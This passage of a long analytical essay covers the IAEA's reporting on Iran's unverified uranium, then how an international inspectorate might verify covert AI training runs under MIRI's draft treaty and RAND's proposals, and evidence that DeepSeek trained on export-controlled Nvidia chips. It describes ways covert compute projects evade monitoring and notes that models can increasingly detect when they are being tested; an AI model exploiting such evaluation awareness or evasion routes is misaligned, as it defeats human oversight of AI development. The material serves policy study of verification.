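Grossi had to report the missing uranium, but he could also have told the Board on 9 June, as he later told CNN, that the agency had no evidence of a current weapons effort. That might not have prevented the strikes, but it would have made the report harder to misquote. The danger was foreseeable, since the Arms Control Association had warned that a censure during American talks with Iran could increase the risk of conflict, and Iran had predicted "ramifications far beyond" its dealings with the agency.

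### The claim that software drove the findings

Another accusation concerns Mosaic, a data-analysis platform made by the American company Palantir. *The IAEA's Mosaic Weapon* (Klarenberg, 2025) describes it as central to the agency's inspection work for a decade. The Ron Paul Institute, an American group opposed to military intervention, claims that Mosaic's output shaped the May report and that the Board's 19–3 vote then gave Israel diplomatic cover. According to the institute, the software infers hostile intent from indirect signs such as metadata and patterns of behaviour. The institute also repeats an Iranian claim that leaked documents show Grossi sharing Mosaic's output with Israel.

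The history of the four sites makes it unlikely that software drove the findings. Inspectors first went to Lavisan-Shian in June 2004, after the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of the clean-up. Netanyahu named Turquzabad in a speech. Laboratories found the uranium particles in samples that inspectors took by hand. The Ron Paul Institute also says Mosaic flagged anomalies at Fordow for the report, whereas Albright and colleagues complain that the agency left Fordow's secret origins out of it.

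A more plausible worry is that software could give bad documents too much influence. ScheerPost's *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran* (2025), which is very hostile to the agency, reports that Ali Vaez of Crisis Group told Bloomberg he feared a little false information in the files stolen by Israel could set off needless inspections. A program that looks for matching details might also count ten papers from one archive as ten confirmations, unless someone has labeled them as sharing an origin. Human analysts make the same mistake, but they can explain their reasoning.

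Grossi answered a question about Mosaic at the United Nations on 30 October 2025. The available account is Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary that warns of possible errors. According to the summary, he said that the agency uses AI tools to sort information, that inspectors draw the conclusions, and that Mosaic doesn't replace inspections in Iran or elsewhere. His reported answer contradicts the main accusation but leaves open how much the sorting influences what analysts read. The agency could address that by publishing how it checks the tools' results, without revealing any intelligence.

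### Uranium that nobody could check

The agency stopped inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium.

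The agency could still give a fairly precise estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile as of 13 June 2025. It put the total at 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that most sensitive material, and the agency had estimated the rest from operating records. By the agency's own measure, 440.9 kilograms would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

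After that date, the agency couldn't say how much uranium had survived, where it was or whether Iran was enriching more. News stories kept citing the 440.9-kilogram figure, sometimes in the present tense, although nobody had checked the stockpile since the war. Readers can easily mistake such a precise figure for a current one.

Others offered answers the agency couldn't confirm. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Iran's foreign minister said the same month that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. In June, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile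 was still where it had been before the strikes, though this isn't a safeguards conclusion.

The agency still had some access. By February 2026, inspectors had been at least once to every facility that the 2025 strikes missed, except a power plant under construction, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. But the bombed sites included the enrichment plants, so the visits revealed little about the material that most worried governments.

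### The vehicles at Isfahan

On 6 February 2026, the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels and check the material, and Iran repeated that the site had come under illegal attack.

Iran might have been removing uranium, repairing the tunnels or sealing the entrance against another attack. Satellite images of vehicles outside can't show which without some sign of what the vehicles carried. The agency was right to treat the traffic as a reason to ask for access. It could also describe the images openly because they were commercial.

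Grossi included the activity in a report on 27 February. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) called it "regular and unexplained" and said inspectors didn't know its purpose. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action had followed the agency's findings twice. The second case is weaker evidence of a causal link. In June 2025 the Board had just made a formal finding against Iran, whereas in February 2026 the agency had mostly reported what it couldn't see. American and Iranian negotiators had also held indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February, with Grossi attending as an adviser, so the war followed the talks almost as closely as it followed the report.

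Calling the traffic "unexplained" was accurate, but it could still alarm a government that already suspected Iran. The agency would have misled the Board by leaving the traffic out, and it had no evidence for an innocent explanation. It could reduce the risk of misreading only by saying what else the images might show and what inspectors would need to see to find out.

The war soon showed how quickly a negative finding can go out of date. In early March, Grossi told the Board that the agency had "no indication" of damage to any nuclear installation. Fine Day Radio reported the remark under the headline *UN nuclear agency disputes Iran's claims about strike on Natanz facility*. According to the agency's June report, satellite images on 3 March showed damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant. Grossi was describing what the agency had seen so far, but the headline treated his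 statement as a rebuttal of Iran.

### The plant that inspectors have never seen

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's vote. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning and the agency cancelled the trip. It has not inspected the plant since.

Intelligence services usually have to persuade the agency that a hidden site exists, but Iran had declared this plant. The agency still doesn't know exactly where it is, whether it contains nuclear material or whether it could operate. Diplomats think it is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its whereabouts remained unknown.

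In February 2026 Iran said that the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks. The agency couldn't confirm this either. It offered to start by examining the design documents elsewhere, such as at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, which would have avoided sending anyone into a damaged tunnel. By June Iran had still not provided access.

Iran mainly argues that no country can accept normal inspections while its enemies are threatening to bomb the inspected sites. The Jerusalem Post reports that in September 2026 Grossi dismissed concern for inspectors' safety as an explanation, because his staff had kept working in Ukraine through a worse war. His answer deals well with safety but doesn't address the fear that an inspection report might help somebody choose targets.

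The agency and Iran each had reasons to distrust the other's handling of secrets. In May 2025 the agency reported that it had conclusive evidence Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. In November 2026 Iran protested against an American reward of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, and suggested the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote back that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

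### The referral and the November 2026 report

On 9 September 2026, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. It ended its finding against Syria the same day. The Iran vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Vaez called the referral "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China can veto any penalty.

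Iran's foreign ministry blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). But the Board had found Iran non-compliant the day before the first attack, for failures since 2019. Iran's argument fits the later dispute over the bombed sites much better, but the resolution dealt with both matters, which made them easy to confuse.

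In his next report, on 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that declared nuclear material had been diverted, according to The Times of Israel. He asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

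The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian text of the restricted report as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Tabnak's introduction stressed that the agency's inability to verify the material didn't prove that Iran had diverted it to weapons. That is correct, but the inability to verify also gives no assurance that Iran hasn't done so, and governments tend to interpret it according to what they already believe.

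How strongly Iran's refusal to admit inspectors suggests concealment depends on how likely an innocent state would be to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a state is hiding material, and that a guilty state would refuse inspectors 90% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse 20% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of concealment to 66%. If an innocent state that had just been bombed would refuse 70% of the time, a refusal raises the chance only to 36%. The agency still considers Iran's refusal a breach of its obligations, but after two wars the refusal is weaker evidence of a hidden bomb programme than it would have been in peacetime.

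## What an inspectorate could check about a covert AI project

Inspectors shut out of Iran's bombed sites know what they are looking for, because they had measured the weight and enrichment level of most of the missing uranium before the war. An inspectorate with a tip about a covert AI project would be looking for a computation that might already have finished, and for the resulting computer file, which somebody could easily copy.

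Researchers have designed several possible inspectorates for AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It published a full draft treaty in November 2025. A second group, mostly at the American research organisation RAND, has examined how states could check compliance with many possible rules on large-scale AI.

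### Nuclear and AI evidence compared

At Varamin in Iran, inspectors found uranium particles at least 15 years after the operators had cleaned out the plant. An AI training run leaves no such residue. The chips give off heat while they work, and when the run ends the operator can use them for something else. An investigator who arrives later has to rely on the model, any logs the operator kept, the bills and the people who were there.

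*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, 2025) builds its scheme around AI chips because electricity has too many other uses to be a good guide, and algorithms and stored data take up very little space.

A big data centre is easy to see. According to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of these chips uses as much power as a small city. Sites with more than about 10,000 usually have electrical substations and a heat signature that satellites can detect. Smaller sites are harder to find, but they also take longer to do anything the draft would prohibit, such as a training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic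 operations.

| H100 chips, or equivalent | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities would have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |

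The times assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed, so a real run would take longer. The schedule is meant to register all but the largest clusters at about the time each could first reach the limit.

These times are short even compared with the IAEA's estimates for turning nuclear material into bomb parts, which range from a week to a year. But a state that passes the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations doesn't necessarily have a dangerous model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations to train its V3 model, which is freely available. Developing a model near the frontier usually takes several months, so an inspectorate might have longer than the table suggests.

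An inspectorate would also have to look for smaller and smaller sites as algorithms improved. A kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker this year as last year, but Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that decline continued for three years, a training run of about 4 × 10²² operations could match what a run of 10²⁴ had achieved at the start. To prevent this, the draft would also restrict research into better algorithms.

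Supply chains probably provide better evidence about AI projects than about nuclear ones. Replying to the objection that states would cheat, MIRI points out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print them, so inspectors could watch a handful of factories. But China is developing its own supply chain, and millions of chips have already left the factory, some of them smuggled.

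Civilian uses of AI hardware make evidence of a covert project harder to interpret. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Enriched uranium also has civilian uses, but an inspector can measure the enrichment and compare it with a limit. No instrument directly measures whether an AI capability is dangerous, so inspectors would have to judge that themselves.

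### Why finding a data centre is only a start

Suppose satellite images confirm that a building in the accused country holds about 10,000 AI chips. The operator might be training a banned model, running an existing chatbot for customers or forecasting the weather. An inspector who got inside could not tell which by sight, because the racks look the same whatever they are computing.

Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to learning how somebody uses it "a large leap". They divide the inspectorate's job into four questions:

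- Did the declared computing happen as the operator described it?
- Did that computing comply with the rules?
- Did known data centres also do large amounts of undeclared work?
- Are there large clusters that nobody declared?

A violator can exploit whichever question the inspectorate is worst at answering, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of catching a violation that falls under that question. A tip about a hidden site mainly concerns undeclared clusters. Even if the tip is right, the inspectorate still has to answer the first two questions before it can say what the operator trained there.

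Patterns of power use may show whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Baker and colleagues consider these patterns too coarse to distinguish permitted training from prohibited training. Inspectors could learn more by testing the model itself, but Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. An unexpectedly capable model would be a reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

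If inspectors found an undeclared hall of 10,000 AI chips today, they would have evidence of secrecy but not much else. MIRI's draft agreement would solve part of this problem by making secrecy itself a violation, as it already is for nuclear plants. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Inspectors could then report the undeclared hall as a violation without knowing what the chips had done.

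### Ways to confirm a tip

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They proposed six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Layer | What it would use | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips sign themselves | The most direct view of the work | Attackers can probably break current features |
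| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar readings | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems and wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are |
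| Interviews | Inspectors' questions to staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | May work without the state's consent | Other governments can't easily check the result |

They think states could eventually become confident in each other's compliance. They also think the three technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done, and that the three layers that rely on people are available sooner but may or may not be reliable. The study is a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. It covers only large-scale work, which it defines as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A smaller project could escape most of these checks.

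A more basic limitation for an inspectorate with a tip is that the technical layers need network taps and sensors installed before the run begins, with the owner's cooperation. The owner of a secret data centre won't cooperate. These layers could still help indirectly, because if inspectors can account for nearly all the chips in known data centres, a covert project has fewer left to use.

Chip tracking is the most direct way to test that. Inspectors could follow samples of chips from the factory to their destruction and compare sales records with what owners declare. If a tip claimed that a site held 10,000 chips, the inspectorate could check whether the accused country's records left that many unaccounted for. But in its reply to the cheating objection, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape tracking. With so many missing, a gap in the records would fit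 almost any tip, so it would add little support to this one.

MIRI thinks the number of chips would probably be too low to be a major concern and expects it to shrink as chips wear out, though it admits this is hard to predict. I find this optimism hard to reconcile with the draft's figures. Even the low guess of 10,000 chips, if all in one place, could exceed the treaty's limit in 28 hours.

Inspections can establish whether a suspected building is a data centre. Baker and colleagues treat inspections, satellite images and public records as a supplement, because inspectors need to know where to go. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites, so an inspectorate that found one site might see only a fraction of the project.

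Workload records could show what the chips did, if the operator kept honest ones. Inspectors could rerun random segments of a declared training run on computers they trust and check that the results roughly match. They could also use power readings to estimate how much work the chips did and subtract what the operator declared. A data centre with 10,000 H100s performs about 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. If their estimate were accurate only to within 10%, inspectors might miss 720,000 chip-hours, enough for more than 10²⁴ operations even if the chips ran at half their peak speed.

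Records that chips sign automatically would be more precise, but Baker and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly broken such security features, sometimes on a small budget. Replacing four million chips with secure ones, at $30,000 each, would cost about $120 billion.

The people working on a covert project may be the best source of information about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, and these counts leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. A secret project of that size would have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet staff regularly in private to give them a chance to speak. Such meetings again work best at known organisations. A government running a secret project could use fewer people, vet them and watch them closely.

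In his 2026 paper, Scher compares 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence-gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects, and thinks governments could start using both, as well as interviews, fairly easily. Most methods of checking how chips are used need considerable research first. He would also have inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips, since a secret project might need those chips to scale up an idea it had developed elsewhere.

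Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. AI research is harder to detect than the weapons programmes intelligence agencies searched for in the past, because only the chips and buildings are physically noticeable and research needs relatively few chips. He cites a study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

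If AI systems take over most AI research, which Scher thinks could happen within several years, a covert project would still need chips but far fewer people. The inspectorate would then have fewer potential witnesses, and it might still depend on them because the technical layers of verification may not be ready.

Reports from different layers may also come from the same source, for example if an engineer tells both the inspectorate and a foreign intelligence service about the same run. An unusual power reading at the site would be separate evidence, but it would be little help in identifying the model the engineer had seen.

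When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate could ask for an explanation, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks at one site, ask the operator to pause the chips or impose partial penalties. A pause stops the possible harm while inspectors investigate, and an innocent operator can resume afterwards. But it costs the operator money and reveals which site the inspectorate suspects.

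### Intelligence under MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty would create a coalition of states under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would do roughly what the IAEA's staff do. It would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, keep a register of chips and receive intelligence. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to adopt the treaty.

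Member states would supply most of the leads. The technical body would have no spy service, and the drafters decided against obliging members to conduct surveillance because they expect fear of superintelligence to be enough motivation. The other main source would be whistleblowers, who would receive protection from retaliation and offers of asylum for themselves and their families. One clause requires a state that discovers a training run over the limit to report it to the technical body and halt it. The duty to halt suggests the drafters were thinking mainly of runs on the state's own territory.

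"Credible information" about dangerous AI activity could trigger a challenge inspection, which the accused state would have to allow within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a member state could watch the site and inspect vehicles leaving it. Such a rule might have helped in Iraq in 1991, when inspectors had to chase a convoy down the motorway. Both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

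But the Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The United States and China would both be members, and the articles on the Council and on inspections don't require an accused member to stand aside, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The drafters modelled the procedure on the chemical weapons treaty, but that treaty gives the accused state no right to refuse an inspection.

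Another difficulty is that the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. An American tip about a Chinese data centre would therefore go straight to China. The body must also protect secrets and conceal whistleblowers' identities unless disclosure is strictly necessary. The same article contains both rules but doesn't establish whether protecting whistleblowers overrides the duty to share, so a report from a Chinese engineer might go to China too.

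If Carnegie and Carson are right about the disclosure dilemma, the United States and China would probably keep their best evidence about each other to themselves, and the technical body would mostly receive intelligence about third countries. Those countries don't see everything the body holds. Other members could see sensitive material if the Council invited them to take part in its deliberations.

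The accused state would at least have a chance to answer. A state that raises a concern under the dispute procedure must notify the accused state, the Director-General and the Council. The accused state must acknowledge the notification within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. That is much faster than nuclear diplomacy, but it gives a guilty state several days' warning unless someone requests a challenge inspection at the same time.

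The provisions on intelligence, inspections and disputes set no rule for publishing an unconfirmed finding. They leave open how much corroboration the technical body would need, how it should express its confidence, whether it should print the accused state's reply and how it would correct a mistake. Two other provisions do deal with publicity:

- The Director-General may share detailed information with the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This power appears in an article about testing declared models, so it is unclear whether it also covers a tip about a secret one.
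- A state that takes a "Protective Action" must publish a statement that identifies its target and explains its purpose. Protective Actions include sabotage and military strikes, and a state may take one on "credible evidence" of a serious violation.

The public might therefore first hear of an unverified allegation in a statement explaining the bombing of a data centre. Under the draft, force is a last resort and the Council reviews its use afterwards. But a review can't undo a strike on an innocent site, and an attacker with a seat on the Council could block any finding against itself.

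Scher and colleagues answer the complaint about vetoes fairly well. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and neither is likely to let a majority of other states send inspectors into its data centres. The draft relies instead on each of them monitoring the other independently. A refusal would also be informative. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectorates can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation. This makes the arrangement workable for two powers with excellent intelligence services, but it helps other states much less, because they would have to decide which of the two to believe.

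MIRI also argues that leaders who shared its fear of extinction would accept very intrusive checks and pay for better ones if the first attempts failed. It calls this "verification at gunpoint". That may be right, but the same fear would make those leaders want less evidence before using force, so false alarms would become more dangerous as the treaty gained support.

One reader of MIRI's reply asked how the treaty would stop a drug cartel, which has money and no interest in joining. A member of the team conceded that non-state groups were a serious problem, but said that governments would crack down on chip smuggling and that few people have the necessary skills. Another common worry is that governments would use the monitoring to suppress dissent or legitimate research. In his 2026 paper, Scher accepts that this is a major risk of several methods. Whistleblower channels are among the least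 intrusive methods, while software that watches researchers' computers would need much stricter limits.

### What older inspection regimes suggest

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it brought together about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students for two days to explore what designers of AI oversight might learn from the data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, a second team, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements.

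In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties with more members, they did so in 53%, and an international body carried out the inspections in the rest. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that mutual inspections become unmanageable with hundreds of states, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

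Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies handled nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, although they handled only 21% of all mechanisms. States seem to prefer a neutral inspector when one accuses another. MIRI's draft departs somewhat from this pattern because it relies heavily on two countries to check each other, even though it is meant to include nearly every country.

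All ten clauses in the database that forbid states to interfere with one another's surveillance come from treaties between two states, as do all seven that prohibit concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a global AI treaty should protect such surveillance, which would be new for a global treaty, and MIRI's draft contains both kinds of clause. But Scher and colleagues trace similar language to the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is open to all states, so the finding may depend on which treaties the database includes.

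These results describe what states have written into treaties, which helps in judging what they might sign. They are much weaker evidence about what works. Several mechanisms may come from the same treaty, 13 is a small number, and the teams had only two days. The counts don't show whether an international body would have caught more violations than rival states did.

The two teams also draw different lessons for the near future. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing AI companies directly and build an international inspectorate later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues concentrate on the inspectorate, proposing a new organisation that continuously monitors electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and sends inspectors to investigate anomalies. It would struggle to hire those inspectors because international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to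 $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Their most original proposal is that unusual readings should automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Historically, states have been reluctant to request one against a country with a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would spare them from making the accusation, and the inspectorate wouldn't have to defend a secret source. The trigger would need a fairly high threshold, because harmless changes in a data centre's work could also look unusual. It would also depend on data from the site or its suppliers, so it would be least useful for a project outside the monitored system.

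### One tip about a hidden training run

Suppose an allied government tells the inspectorate that a building abroad holds 10,000 AI chips and that the operator is using them for a banned training run. As in the earlier example of a hidden enrichment plant, the prior probability is 5%, and one report raises the probability to 34%. The figures in this example are again illustrative, and the prior is even more of a guess than before because no inspectorate has confirmed a hidden training run.

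| | Enrichment plant | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after one report | 34% | 34% |
| New evidence | A photograph that appears to show centrifuges | Satellite images of a large data centre |
| Chance of seeing this if the allegation is false | 5% | 60% |
| Estimate after the new evidence | 91% | 47% |
| Chance that inspectors find evidence of a real violation after it has ended | 80% | 30% |
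| Estimate if inspectors find nothing | 70% | 40% |

The satellite images add little evidence of a covert training run because the ally may have seen an ordinary data centre and misjudged its purpose. A photograph of centrifuges is much harder to explain innocently. The inspection also does less to clear an innocent AI operator. If inspectors find nothing at the suspected enrichment plant, the odds of a violation fall to about a fifth of what they were before the inspection. For the suspected training run, they fall only to about three-quarters, because even a real run would have left few traces.

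The threshold for publishing may change while the inspectorate is deciding. If a false alarm does 100 units of harm and a prompt warning would prevent 300, the inspectorate should publish when the intelligence is more than 25% likely to be correct, so an estimate of 47% is enough. Suppose the training run then finishes, the operator copies the model to other places, and a warning can now prevent only 100 units of harm. The threshold rises to 50%, and the inspectorate should stay silent although its evidence is the same. A hidden enrichment plant usually takes longer to become dangerous, and inspectors can still seal the building or remove the uranium after the plant starts operating.

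A false alarm might do more harm than this if another state responded by starting its own banned run. The harm could then be 300 units, and the threshold would be 50% even while the first run was under way. The inspectorate would need better evidence, perhaps testimony from a site engineer. If such testimony were five times as likely when the allegation was true as when it was false, it would raise the estimate from 47% to 81%.

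The harm from a missed violation is the hardest figure to estimate, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Many training runs just over the limit would probably be harmless, but MIRI fears that one much larger run could kill everybody. A government that shares this fear might act on a very small chance of a violation, as some leaders were prepared to do over Iraq. MIRI mentions a proposal for a closely supervised "shadow" project, which would use as many chips as a covert project might have, to show how far the covert project could get. The results might improve the estimate, but the shadow project could produce the dangerous model, and MIRI takes no firm position on the proposal.

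The inspectorate could also publish a narrower claim. If a treaty required states to declare large clusters, the inspectorate could report that the building appears to be an undeclared data centre and that the state has refused access, and leave out the allegation about training. The IAEA's Board similarly relied on North Korea's refusal of access in 1993.

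## Public claims of concealed AI training, and the rules for publishing reports

North Korea had signed an agreement that let inspectors ask for access, so its refusal was itself a violation. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has no such agreement with anyone outside China. American officials have repeatedly accused it of getting round US export controls, which since 2022 have restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China.

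The controls don't forbid training a model, and for most of this period a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. To establish a violation, an accuser therefore has to show which chips DeepSeek used, where they were and how it got them.

### Three allegations against DeepSeek

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade US export controls. The official declined to describe the shell companies further or say whether the attempt had worked. The official also said DeepSeek was helping China's military and appeared more than 150 times in defence procurement records, which Reuters could not verify.

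DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a slower version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company had claimed.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get the most out of its H800s for its R1 model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Because Moolenaar was criticising Nvidia, his letter is fairly good evidence that R1 used H800s, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek also owned H100s.

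The second allegation came in December 2025, when the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged method: smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the equipment makers to inspect the sites, then dismantled everything and shipped it to China. The Information did not name the countries.

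Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiated evidence of such "phantom data centers" and had received no tips about them, according to ICTbusiness. It called the idea far-fetched but said it pursued every tip. Nvidia's reply is weaker than a denial because the alleged scheme was designed to pass the inspections that Nvidia and its partners would rely on.

The third and most specific allegation came on 23 February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the American chips before releasing the model. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official would not say how the government knew this or how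 DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

Nobody directly denied the official's claim. Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond, and the Chinese embassy complained in general terms about the politicisation of trade and technology. Reuters described the official's statement as the US government's confirmation of The Information's earlier smuggling story. Readers could not tell whether the confirmation was independent, because the story's unnamed sources might have been officials who had read the same intelligence.

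### What DeepSeek's V4 model revealed

In late April 2026, DeepSeek released V4, presumably the model the official had meant, in a large version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. At first the release seemed to suggest that DeepSeek had moved away from Nvidia chips. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* emphasised that DeepSeek had optimised V4 for chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which announced full support for the model. AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (2026) went further and claimed that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei and Cambricon chips.

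A model that runs well on Huawei chips may still have been trained on others. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) judged that V4 probably still relied on Nvidia chips, and quoted Chinese reporting that an attempt to move training to Huawei chips had contributed to the model's delay.

Better evidence came on 12 November from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a nonprofit called Unemployment Labs. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Before training, software sets these to random-looking values generated from a single number called a seed. The software divides this work among the chip's processing units, so chips with different numbers of units put the same values in different places. Training changes most of the values but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training data.

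DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would reproduce the surviving values. He then tried the best matches on real chips. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that a Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows DePue had selected from V4-Flash's weights. An H100 reproduced the surviving values of DeepSeek's older V3 model. Neither chip could reproduce the values the other had matched.

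Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* also reports that the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. A specially configured AMD chip, which American rules also restrict, can imitate the Blackwell layout, but DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for V4-Pro.

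The February claim had several parts, and the new evidence bears on them very differently:

| What the official claimed | Evidence by late November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used Blackwell chips | The starting values of both V4 models match them | Well supported |
| DeepSeek trained the model on them | A developer could start a model on one chip and train it on another, though this would be unusual | Likely but unproven |
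| The chips were probably in Inner Mongolia | No published evidence | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek might have violated export controls | It could have rented chips abroad | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek would remove the traces | At least one trace survived | Wrong about this trace |

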